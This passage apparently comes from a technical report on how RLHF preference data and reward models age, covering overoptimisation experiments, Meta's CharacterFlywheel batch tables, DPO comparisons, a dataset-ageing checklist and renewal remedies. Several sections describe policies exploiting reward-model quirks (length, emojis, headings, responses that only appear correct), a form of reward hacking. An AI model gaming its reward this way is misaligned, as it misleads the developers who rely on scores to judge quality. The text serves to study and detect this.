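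Optimisation widens the gap because it searches for high scores, and some high scores are mistakes. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a quirk that the reward model overrates enough to score it above all the others. The quirk would barely affect the results of a test on random responses. But if a developer generates 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that it has the quirk. Policy training then makes the quirk more common, and if annotators never saw it, the preference data has no labels that discourage it.

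While building Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons every week from their latest models, because they found that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses unlike its training data. The average response grew from 159 tokens (words or parts of words) in the first weekly batch to 259 in the fourteenth. By then, a reward model trained only on the first batch would have been judging responses about 60% longer, on average, than those in its training data. Meta's CharacterFlywheel team later measured this kind of loss of accuracy by testing reward models on batches collected after their training data.

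In 2026, researchers were still designing methods to address this problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's changing internal states into the reward model, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* keeps updating the reward model on the policy's own responses during training.

The main sign of drift is a rising score that no independent judgement supports. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to watch for changes in the score distribution, disagreement between checkers, and responses with unusually high scores but weak independent validation.

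### Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments

The classic measurements of overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, date from the time of GPT-3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then used best-of-N and PPO to raise the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

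The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score rises faster at first if α is larger, and stops rising sooner if β is larger. For best-of-N, it peaks at d = α / 2β. If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the developer picks the best of about 1,400 responses. Doubling β halves the peak score and moves the peak to the best of about 12. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

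Gao and colleagues expect most of the fall to come from responses leaving the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better within that range, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Their reason is that random errors in the proxy don't easily explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, true quality still rises by half a point on average for each point the score gains.

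More data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A single pass through four times as much data improved the results, but four passes through the original data did no better than one.

The team also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from the same reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A reward model can thus be less useful to a stronger policy simply because the policy has less to learn from it, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

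Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh data. Dividing the same total distance d into k equal stages, and training a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k, or about 1.4 × β × d with four stages. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

The experiments leave out human error, because the gold model's labels always match its own scores. In practice, annotators can prefer a response that only appears to do what they want, which gives the policy something else to exploit.

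### How far a fixed dataset can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can usefully train a policy with a given number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

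K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.3σ. Ten times as many comparisons support a divergence of 7.6 and a gain of at most 3.9σ, which is only a fifth higher.

The team tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The bound explains why gains from a fixed dataset run out, but not why quality then falls, since a policy that meets the bound just stops improving.

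### Version 12 of CharacterFlywheel

Meta saw overoptimisation with real users. Nie and colleagues gave each new version of their chat model to a random group of users for seven days and compared the group with users of the current version. They measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth of engagement) and how much they used them when they did (depth). They also recorded how often their reward models preferred the new version's responses to the current version's.

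On user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12's responses 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the kind of user traffic that the reward model's training data came from. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning and keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally about 60%. Engagement rose again with the next three versions, but one failed release is weak evidence for an exact limit.

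Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. Emojis alone can't explain version 12's failure, because version 11 had the same jump and did very well. Old data can't easily explain it either, because Meta refreshed its data with every version. If a developer optimises hard enough, a single round can take a policy outside the range of even recent data.

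### The differences between responses narrow

As models improve, annotators more often have to choose between two good responses. Llama 2's annotators chose the better response in each pair and graded how much better it was. Over 14 weekly batches, the share of pairs graded "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share graded "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models writing the later responses.

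This shift can make an unchanged reward model look worse. The table combines the real accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model on each grade with invented shares of each grade in an early and a late batch.

| Annotator's grade | Reward model's accuracy | Early batch (assumed) | Late batch (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 40% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 35% |
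| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 10% | 30% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **70.2%** | **62.7%** |

Overall accuracy falls by 7.5 percentage points even though the reward model scores every kind of pair as well as before. Narrowing therefore lowers overall accuracy while accuracy within each grade stays the same. If the responses have also drifted, accuracy will probably fall within the grades too.

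Reliably labeling a pair of responses takes many more labels when the two are close. If 80% of judges would prefer one response, about seven independent labels are enough to put the majority two standard errors above an even split. If only 55% would prefer it, this takes about 400.

As the differences between a model's responses narrow, older pairs also become less useful. A dataset made up mostly of pairs with wide differences teaches a reward model to reject responses that the current policy no longer writes, and it has few of the close comparisons now needed to improve the policy. However, the loss may be smaller than it appears from the accuracy figures. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy.

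### Ratings reach the top of the scale

Attribute ratings can saturate in the same way. Wang and colleagues used the same 0-to-4 coherence scale in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, but stronger models wrote the responses in HelpSteer2.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Standard deviation of coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Mean helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 |

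If every rating is a whole number, a mean coherence rating of 3.64 requires at least 64% of responses to have the top rating of 4. If the ratings of the two responses in a pair are also independent, both responses would have a 4 in at least 41% of pairs, and in those pairs the ratings don't show which response is more coherent.

When ratings saturate, their mean is near the top of the scale and their spread shrinks. This can also lower kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, because kappa compares their disagreements with the variation in the ratings, and little variation remains. After filtering, kappa in HelpSteer2 was 0.428 for coherence, compared with 0.791 for helpfulness. Part of that difference may come from the filtering, which selected for agreement on helpfulness.

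Helpfulness ratings became more spread out with the better models, so a reward model can learn more from them. The prompts also changed, from business tasks averaging about 2,500 characters to mostly conversational requests averaging about 700, so stronger models may not explain the whole change in coherence ratings.

### Prompts become too easy

A prompt is useful only if the policy's responses to it differ in quality. Once a policy answers a simple factual question correctly every time, comparing its answers can still teach a reward model about style but not about accuracy. A prompt set is becoming less useful if judges find all of the policy's responses equally good on a growing share of its prompts.

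Meta planned for this with Llama 2 by telling annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Touvron and colleagues had a reward model score responses to prompts from each batch, and the scores fell from batch to batch, which suggested that the prompts were getting harder. This is weak evidence, because a reward model's scores are not strictly comparable between prompts. Nie and colleagues found that low scores were an unreliable measure of difficulty because they often reflected features such as the length of the conversation.

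They did find that recent prompts were more useful. They trained two copies of a chat model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth. But each prompt included the conversation so far, so the older prompts contained earlier models' replies. The older prompts may have been less useful because those replies no longer resembled the current model's, even if the users' requests were just as hard.

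### AI judges fall behind

An AI judge can label a pair reliably only if it can detect what makes one response better. When a policy becomes better than the judge at a task, the judge may miss an error in a difficult proof and prefer it to a correct proof that is explained less clearly. The judge then becomes less suitable for labelling new responses, though its old labels are as accurate as before. A developer can check for this by having experts or a stronger judge relabel a sample of old and recent pairs. If they overturn many more labels on the hardest recent pairs than on the older ones, the judge is probably too weak to label the new responses.

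The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs, while Meta's own reward model agreed on 63.2%. Llama 2 had not overtaken GPT-4, so the low agreement more likely reflects Meta's particular guidelines and pairs of responses that were close in quality. The result does show that a strong general judge can be a poor substitute for the intended annotators even before any policy overtakes it.

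### Users want something else

A label can also become outdated because people's expectations change. If today's annotators judge old pairs under the old instructions and consistently reverse the earlier choices, preferences have probably shifted, because random disagreement would reverse labels in both directions.

In CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues revised their annotation questions in response to user feedback, newly discovered faults and new features. When the characters became able to generate images, for instance, the team needed judgements on whether a picture suited the conversation, which text-only pairs could not provide. The product's requirements had changed, but users had not necessarily reversed any earlier preference. Meta also kept its guidelines largely consistent so that old and new labels would remain compatible.

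### Two weak answers can still teach what is better

A dataset does not necessarily lose value with age. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it already writes better responses than either. They removed all UltraFeedback responses by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger, then trained two newer Llama models on the remaining pairs. The table gives average scores on eight tests.

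| Model | Before training | After imitating the chosen responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The models got worse when they were trained to copy the chosen responses, but improved slightly when they were trained to prefer those same responses to the rejected ones. If both responses share a fault, comparing them doesn't train the model to adopt it, and the difference between them can still move the model towards better answers.

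A simpler experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. After Geng and colleagues used DPO to train it to prefer responses with three such sections over responses with two, it wrote an average of 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training the original model to imitate the three-section responses instead reduced the number to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged. The model had learned from the unequal pairs to write more sections, but those pairs included no examples of too many. If the chosen response in an old dataset is usually longer, DPO can exaggerate length in the same way.

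The method also worked on a larger scale. Tulu 3, an open model, was trained on responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and on GPT-4o's judgements of them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts and starting model, but took every chosen response from a model with about three billion parameters and every rejected one from a smaller model in the same family. They needed no judge, and their policy matched Tulu 3's average on 11 tests. However, the chosen responses could not be much worse than what the policy already wrote. Above that minimum, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses mattered most. So a dataset could stay useful for several generations of models, then lose much of its value once its best responses are much worse than what newer models write.

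Reward models can also benefit from older data. Touvron and colleagues kept open datasets such as HH-RLHF in their training mixture after collecting more than a million comparisons of their own. They saw no harm from the older data and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit.

A dataset's age is also a poor guide to its quality. The Llama model scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on the first HelpSteer, but 73.9% with HH-RLHF and 79.1% with OpenAssistant, which are both older. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recommends on-policy data but acknowledges that the need for it "is not well documented".

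### Why DPO may age differently

A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, so its training data must prepare it for responses that don't exist yet. Basic DPO only needs the recorded pairs to move the policy in a useful direction, which may be why old pairs can still help. The same pairs may be much less useful for training a reward model, as Melikidze and colleagues found with pairs from one large and one small model.

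DPO has a different weakness with old data. It changes the probabilities of the recorded responses, but a much-improved policy may almost never produce anything like them. The training then improves the policy's usual responses only if its effects generalize to them. A reward model can score those usual responses directly, if it is still accurate on them.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace gold scores. Smaller models and models held closer to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

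A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because its probabilities imply a score for any response. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores with those of separate reward models trained on the same data. On unused pairs from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the separate reward model more accurate in 52% of runs. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in 95% of runs. Across the distribution shifts tested, the implied scores were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

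The implied scores were also less accurate than the separate reward model when only the responses changed. The team trained both kinds of scorer on UltraFeedback, then tested them on newer Llama 3 models' answers to prompts from the same dataset. The team also used each scorer to choose the pairs for two more rounds of DPO on a small Gemma model. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implied scores. A developer who wants to use old preference data to label a newer model's responses is therefore better off training a separate reward model on that data.

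Meta used both approaches for CharacterFlywheel. Nie and colleagues applied DPO to a small set of preference pairs, including some left over from Llama 3.1, to make urgent fixes to safety and style. To raise engagement, they used reinforcement learning with newly trained reward models and recent prompts.

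## Measuring whether a dataset has aged

A developer with dated batches of preference data can test for ageing directly by training one reward model on the data collected up to each date and testing every model on pairs from every batch. In a table of the results, each row shows how well one model performs on data collected after its training data, and each column shows how much newer training data helps on a single batch.

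### Meta's table of batches

Nie and colleagues published such a table for CharacterFlywheel, with four batches from September to December 2024. Annotators read an existing conversation and chose the more engaging of two replies. Each reward model was trained on every batch up to the date in the first column.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
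|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model scored 15 percentage points lower on a batch dated only 25 days after its own, then stayed at about the same level for two more months. It was 22.5 points above chance on its own batch and 7.2 points above on the October batch. If its advantage had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have scored about 52% in November and 51% in December. The early drop and the level scores after it suggest differences between the batches more than gradual aging of the data.

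A second dataset is less informative. Its annotators chatted with the characters themselves and judged the replies turn by turn. The September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three. Its accuracy had already fallen to about chance by October, so the later scores can't show any further decline.

Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures relatively distinct preference patterns. Over those months Meta also changed the chat model, its features and some annotation questions, so the table can't show which changes mattered.

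It does give some evidence against a change in taste. If annotators had begun to reverse their earlier preferences, adding the later labels should have lowered accuracy on the September batch, but it rose slightly. The evidence is limited because every later model also trained on the September data. A model trained only on December's pairs would be a stricter test.

Training on all earlier batches also makes it hard to separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. Adding the October data did not improve accuracy on the November batch. Adding the November data raised accuracy on the December batch by 6.4 points, but that model had both more and newer data. A developer can separate the two effects by training one reward model per batch, each on the same number of pairs.

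Noisy test labels make any such drop look smaller than it is. If a reward model picks the truly preferred response with probability a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

With one wrong label in five, a measured fall from 72.5% to 57.2% would correspond to a real fall from 87.5% to 62%.

### What steady ageing looks like

Web text provides a useful comparison because it covers more than a decade. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small language model on each year of three large text collections and tested each model on every year. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself:

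excess loss = loss of the model from year s on text from year t − loss of the model from year t on the same text

The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with distance. It was also larger when a model moved from past to future than in the opposite direction. Preference data need not behave the same way, but the same subtraction works on Meta's table. Here the gap is the accuracy of the model trained up to the test batch minus the accuracy of the older model:

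| Older model | One batch later | Two batches later | Three batches later |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 14.9 points | 16.7 points | 16.7 points |
| October | 16.8 points | 18.7 points | – |
| November | 12.3 points | – | – |

For both the September and October models, nearly the whole gap appears at the first new batch, and the second adds about two points. Those two points may reflect slow decay, but four batches over three months are too few to establish a rate.

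A clear trend over time can come from the way people collect the data. In Thomas and colleagues' three collections, the mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017. That year Common Crawl, the archive they all draw on, expanded its coverage, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A preference dataset can shift just as abruptly when a developer changes its annotation company or its source of prompts.

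Old test results also become less useful. Thomas and colleagues used each model's past scores on LiveCodeBench to predict its score in a later month. The error more than doubled when the past score was 12 months old instead of one month old. An average over all dates can therefore be misleading. Meta's September reward model scored 65.2% on all the data up to December but only 56% to 58% on data newer than its own batch, which had raised the average.

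### Comparing datasets on one base model

Most developers don't have a series of batches from one source, so they compare published datasets of different ages, which requires training the same base model on each. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer2 with Llama 3 70B and reported RewardBench accuracy by category. The overall figure leaves out the benchmark's optional older test sets.

| Training data | Released | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Older test sets |
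|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 66.5% |

The newest dataset has the highest overall score, but the others do not rank in order of age. HelpSteer came out 19 months after HH-RLHF and scored almost eight points lower. Its prompts were all business tasks, a single model wrote its responses, and each response had one annotator. Any of these could explain the low score better than age.

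The choice of test also changes the ranking. On ordinary chat, the oldest dataset, HH-RLHF, did best. It led again on the older test sets, which include noisy pairs from HH-RLHF itself. HelpSteer2 came last on those sets, though only 2.3 points separated the four datasets. A developer who looked only at these two columns would conclude that preference data doesn't age.

Wang and colleagues also trained all four reward models with the same settings, after searching for a good learning rate. If they ran that search on HelpSteer2, the settings may have suited it best. They attribute part of HelpSteer2's lead to training on ratings instead of choices, but that can't explain its 22.7-point lead over the first HelpSteer, which has the same five types of ratings.

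In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on HelpSteer3-Preference, on parts of it, and on three slightly older datasets.

| Training data | Released | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Preference | October 2024 | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | December 2024 | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all parts | March 2025 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
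| HelpSteer3-Preference, general part | March 2025 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | March 2025 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | March 2025 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

Reward models trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference scored 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.3 points higher on JudgeBench than those trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. The general part of the newer dataset is the closest match to HelpSteer2-Preference, since neither includes code or languages other than English. It has about twice as many pairs and takes its prompts from a more recent chat log, but models trained on it scored nearly the same as those trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, so a one-point difference there is well within random error. On these two tests, HelpSteer2-Preference had not measurably aged after five months.

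The clear gains came from training on only part of the new dataset. Compared with reward models trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, those trained on the English parts scored 5.1 points higher on JudgeBench, and those trained on the multilingual part scored 5.1 points higher on RM-Bench.

The same data would have looked much older if the comparison had not held the base model fixed. NVIDIA's earlier reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's ratings and preferences, scored 70.7% on RM-Bench. It used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as its base model and a different training procedure. Retraining on HelpSteer2-Preference with the newer base model and procedure raised the score by 6.6 points to 77.3%, even though the data was no newer.

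Other researchers have compared datasets under fixed conditions, but without sorting them by date. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four public datasets and measured accuracy on each dataset's own test pairs and, separately, on RewardBench. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found no systematic comparison of DPO datasets that kept the training the same, so it compared five that way. Both papers chose datasets that researchers often use, so the effect of age can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them.

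### Separating age from other causes

In HelpSteer3-Preference, the age of the prompts may explain little of the difference in reward model scores. The multilingual and code prompts come from ShareGPT, while the general and science prompts come from WildChat, which ends a year later. Of the reward models trained on each part, the multilingual model scored highest on RM-Bench, at 82.4%, and the code model scored lowest, at 73.5%, with the two models trained on newer prompts in between. Much of the multilingual model's lead comes from its weaker preference for length and formatting.

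The code part also shows that suitable data can look outdated when a test uses different criteria for quality. A reward model trained on it scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions, while one trained only on science and mathematics scored 68.5%. NVIDIA's annotators judged comments and coding style as well as correctness, but RM-Bench counts only correctness, and its correct solutions often lack comments. Newer labels collected under the same instructions would probably have the same problem.

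Dataset size is easier to rule out as the reason a newer dataset does better, because HelpSteer2 produced a better reward model on RewardBench than HH-RLHF did, with about a sixteenth as many pairs. A fair test of age should still use equal numbers of pairs, since a new batch can produce a worse reward model than an old one just because it is smaller.

A dataset can also seem to have aged when its responses came from different models than the one being trained. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and various Llama and Mistral models. The reward model agreed with human assessors on only 56% of response pairs from the language model it was meant to help train.

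Length explains part of this failure. On summaries, the table compares the reward model's accuracy on other models' responses with its accuracy on responses from their own model:

| Summaries | Other models' responses | Their own model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 78.1% | 71.7% |
| Better response is shorter | 59.4% | 33.7% |

Accuracy fell mostly on pairs where the better summary was shorter. On the new responses, the reward model still tended to score longer summaries higher, but most of what else it had learned no longer helped it identify the better one.

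These results don't measure the effect of time. Language models released in the same month can write very differently. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, for instance, Llama models tend to reason in fewer, more structured steps than Qwen models, which write at greater length. Two responses from one model are also likely to be closer in quality than two from different models, and so harder to rank. Kutalev and Markoff would have needed to train a second reward model on the same number of pairs from their own model to tell how much of the loss came from the mismatch.

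Replacing one part of a dataset at a time is the cleanest way to find out which part has aged. Melikidze and colleagues came close to doing this. They kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 preference data, then generated and labelled new responses. Their best methods beat the original datasets, so the old prompts were still useful. But they changed the responses, the judge and the way of choosing pairs all at once, so the gain can't be attributed to newer responses alone. With Skywork's prompts, the original pairs produced better reward models than the new pairs did.

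Prompts can go out of date. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, found that the site's prompts change over time and that developers with recent prompts have an advantage in predicting later results. Before paying for any labels, a developer can check whether a dataset's prompts have aged by comparing their languages, subjects and lengths with those of recent requests.

### Whether the judges have changed

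Relabelling the same responses later tests whether the labels have aged. Chatbot Arena provided a natural experiment of this kind because it kept showing visitors some models that never changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast on pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors could prefer either answer, declare a tie or say that both were bad.

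For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise persisted after the researchers controlled for prompt language and difficulty. It also appeared among votes from the same network address, which they used to follow individual voters.

Visitors did not change their minds in 2024 about which model was better. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a side showed no trend. Comparisons therefore seem to age better than absolute ratings, at least over this period. But this evidence is only about whole models. The log contains no text, so Chen and colleagues could not check whether visitors had come to prefer, say, shorter answers. Opposite shifts on different prompts could also cancel out.

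Rising standards can also hide progress. An average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored an estimated 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes on the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Rising standards may also have hidden progress in NVIDIA's datasets, where the mean helpfulness rating barely rose from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 although much stronger models wrote the later responses. Stricter annotators or harder prompts could each explain this. Having the HelpSteer2 annotators rate a sample of the HelpSteer responses would show which.

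Frozen responses measure this change directly. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it from the votes on a given model. This correction reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer who collects ratings can make a similar correction by including a fixed set of old responses in every round. If the average rating of those old responses falls from 3.0 to 2.7, a new response rated 2.9 would probably have received about 3.2 in the earlier round.

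### Old data that still works

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* includes a table of results from testing three datasets against one another. Each column corresponds to an ordinary reward model trained on one of the datasets.

| Test pairs | Trained on HH-RLHF (2022) | Trained on UltraFeedback (2023) | Trained on Skywork-Preference (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 58.1% | 61.9% |
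| UltraFeedback | 71.1% | 81.1% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-Preference | 74.0% | 82.6% | 92.6% |

A model trained on crowdworkers' choices from 2022 predicted the preferences in UltraFeedback's pairs almost as well as one trained on Skywork's much newer collection. The largest gap, 18.6 points, was for the model trained on the oldest dataset and tested on the newest, as we would expect from ageing. But newer data also transferred badly to older pairs. The UltraFeedback model scored 14.1 points below the HH-RLHF model on HH-RLHF's test, while the HH-RLHF model scored only 10 points below the UltraFeedback model on UltraFeedback's. Ageing should mainly hurt models trained on old data and tested on new pairs, whereas differences in subject, in who judged the pairs and in which models wrote the responses can produce gaps in both directions.

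The HH-RLHF model's 10-point gap on UltraFeedback is also smaller than the 14.9 points that Meta's September model lost within a month. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the datasets have different amounts of label noise. Even so, the time between two datasets is a poor guide to how much their pairs differ.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a reward stays accurate while a policy changes. Their reward is a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They adjusted the estimates with two parameters, a and b:

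reward = σ( a × log( p / (1 − p) ) + b )

Here p is the original estimate, and a and b were fitted once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The frozen reward was then used to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps.

Over the policy's 25,600 answers, the reward's probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by an average of 0.074. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's accuracy throughout training, so the policy had not learned to inflate its score. The policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard test, as much as a policy trained with the answer key.

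The reward did not transfer to harder problems. On problems the starting model mostly got wrong, the reward gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend refitting the two parameters on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. Their result is encouraging for old labels, but it covers only one small policy and questions with a definite answer. The old labels were also used to fit only two parameters, while a preference dataset has to teach a reward model what people like.

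Judgements of research papers held up over time as well. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes models trained on preferences between papers and tested on two periods, the later with 904 pairs from 2025. The smaller model scored 80.9% in one period and 80.4% in the other, and the larger one 83.4% and 81.4%. Neither difference is larger than the random error expected with 904 pairs. Standards for a good paper may change more slowly than what people want from a chatbot, and papers don't change in response to the reward model the way a policy's outputs do.

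### A checklist for testing a dataset

1. Record the date, prompt source, response models, annotators and version of the guidelines for every pair. Set aside some prompts from each batch for testing.
2. Compare the dataset's prompts with recent requests by subject, language and length.
3. Train one reward model per batch, with the same base model, settings and number of pairs. Repeat at least one run to see how much the results vary by chance.
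4. Test every model on every batch, with several labels per test pair. At about 70% accuracy, 1,000 pairs per batch give a difference between two batches a margin of error of four points, and 200 pairs give nine.
5. For each batch, subtract the older model's accuracy from that of the batch's own model. Look at this gap separately for each subject, and for clear and close preferences.
6. Mix a sample of old pairs into the current labelling work without telling the annotators. Use the old guidelines for half of the sample, to separate a change in people from a change in instructions.
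7. Have the current policy write new responses to the old prompts, and label those too. Train a reward model on them and compare it with one trained on the old pairs.
8. Before replacing anything, train the policy briefly with the old and new reward models and have people compare the results.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap widens with each later batch | Responses or requests are drifting steadily |
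| The gap appears at the first new batch and then stays level | The batches differ in how the developer collected them |
| Accuracy falls on new batches, but their own models do no better | The new pairs are closer in quality, or their labels are noisier |
| New responses to old prompts close the gap | The old responses have aged, but the prompts are still useful |
| Only new prompts close the gap | Users are asking for different things |
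| Annotators find most new responses to old prompts equally good | The prompts have become too easy |
| Annotators consistently reverse old choices under the old guidelines | Preferences have changed |
| Ratings of old responses fall, but their order stays the same | Standards have risen |
| Experts overturn an AI judge's labels far more often on recent pairs | The judge is too weak for the new responses |

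## Renewing the data: collecting, reusing and correcting

Once a developer knows which part of a preference dataset is out of date, replacing only that part is usually the cheapest fix. New comparisons from people can fix almost any problem with the dataset, but they cost the most and take weeks to collect.

| Remedy | New human labels | Main cost | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect new comparisons | Yes | Annotators' time | Data that arrives after the model has moved on |
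| Keep old pairs alongside new ones | None beyond the new batch | Longer reward-model training | Labels that people would now reverse |
| Reweight old pairs | None | Retraining the reward model | Missing kinds of response, changed opinions |
| Recheck public pairs | Some | AI judges and a few careful annotators | Missing kinds of response |
| Write new responses to old prompts | Optional | Generating and judging responses | Outdated prompts |
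| Use checkable answers or written criteria | None per response | Writing the tests or criteria | Qualities that nobody can specify |

### Collecting fresh comparisons

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern by training new reward models and policies on fresh comparisons roughly every week. Their reward models had been unreliable for high-scoring responses, which were rare in the training data, and each better policy produced more of them. Meta also collected comparisons weekly for Llama 2, in 14 batches that averaged about 100,000 each. For Llama 3's image tasks, Meta drew the responses from a pool of recent models and changed the pool every week.

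A developer who buys comparisons from a data company has less control over the timing. In the six-week, $500,000 contract that Lambert describes, the buyer hopes to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. If the buyer's training process isn't ready by then, annotators keep judging responses from a model the buyer no longer trusts. The work is hard to postpone because data companies schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and code. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that they never use in a final model.

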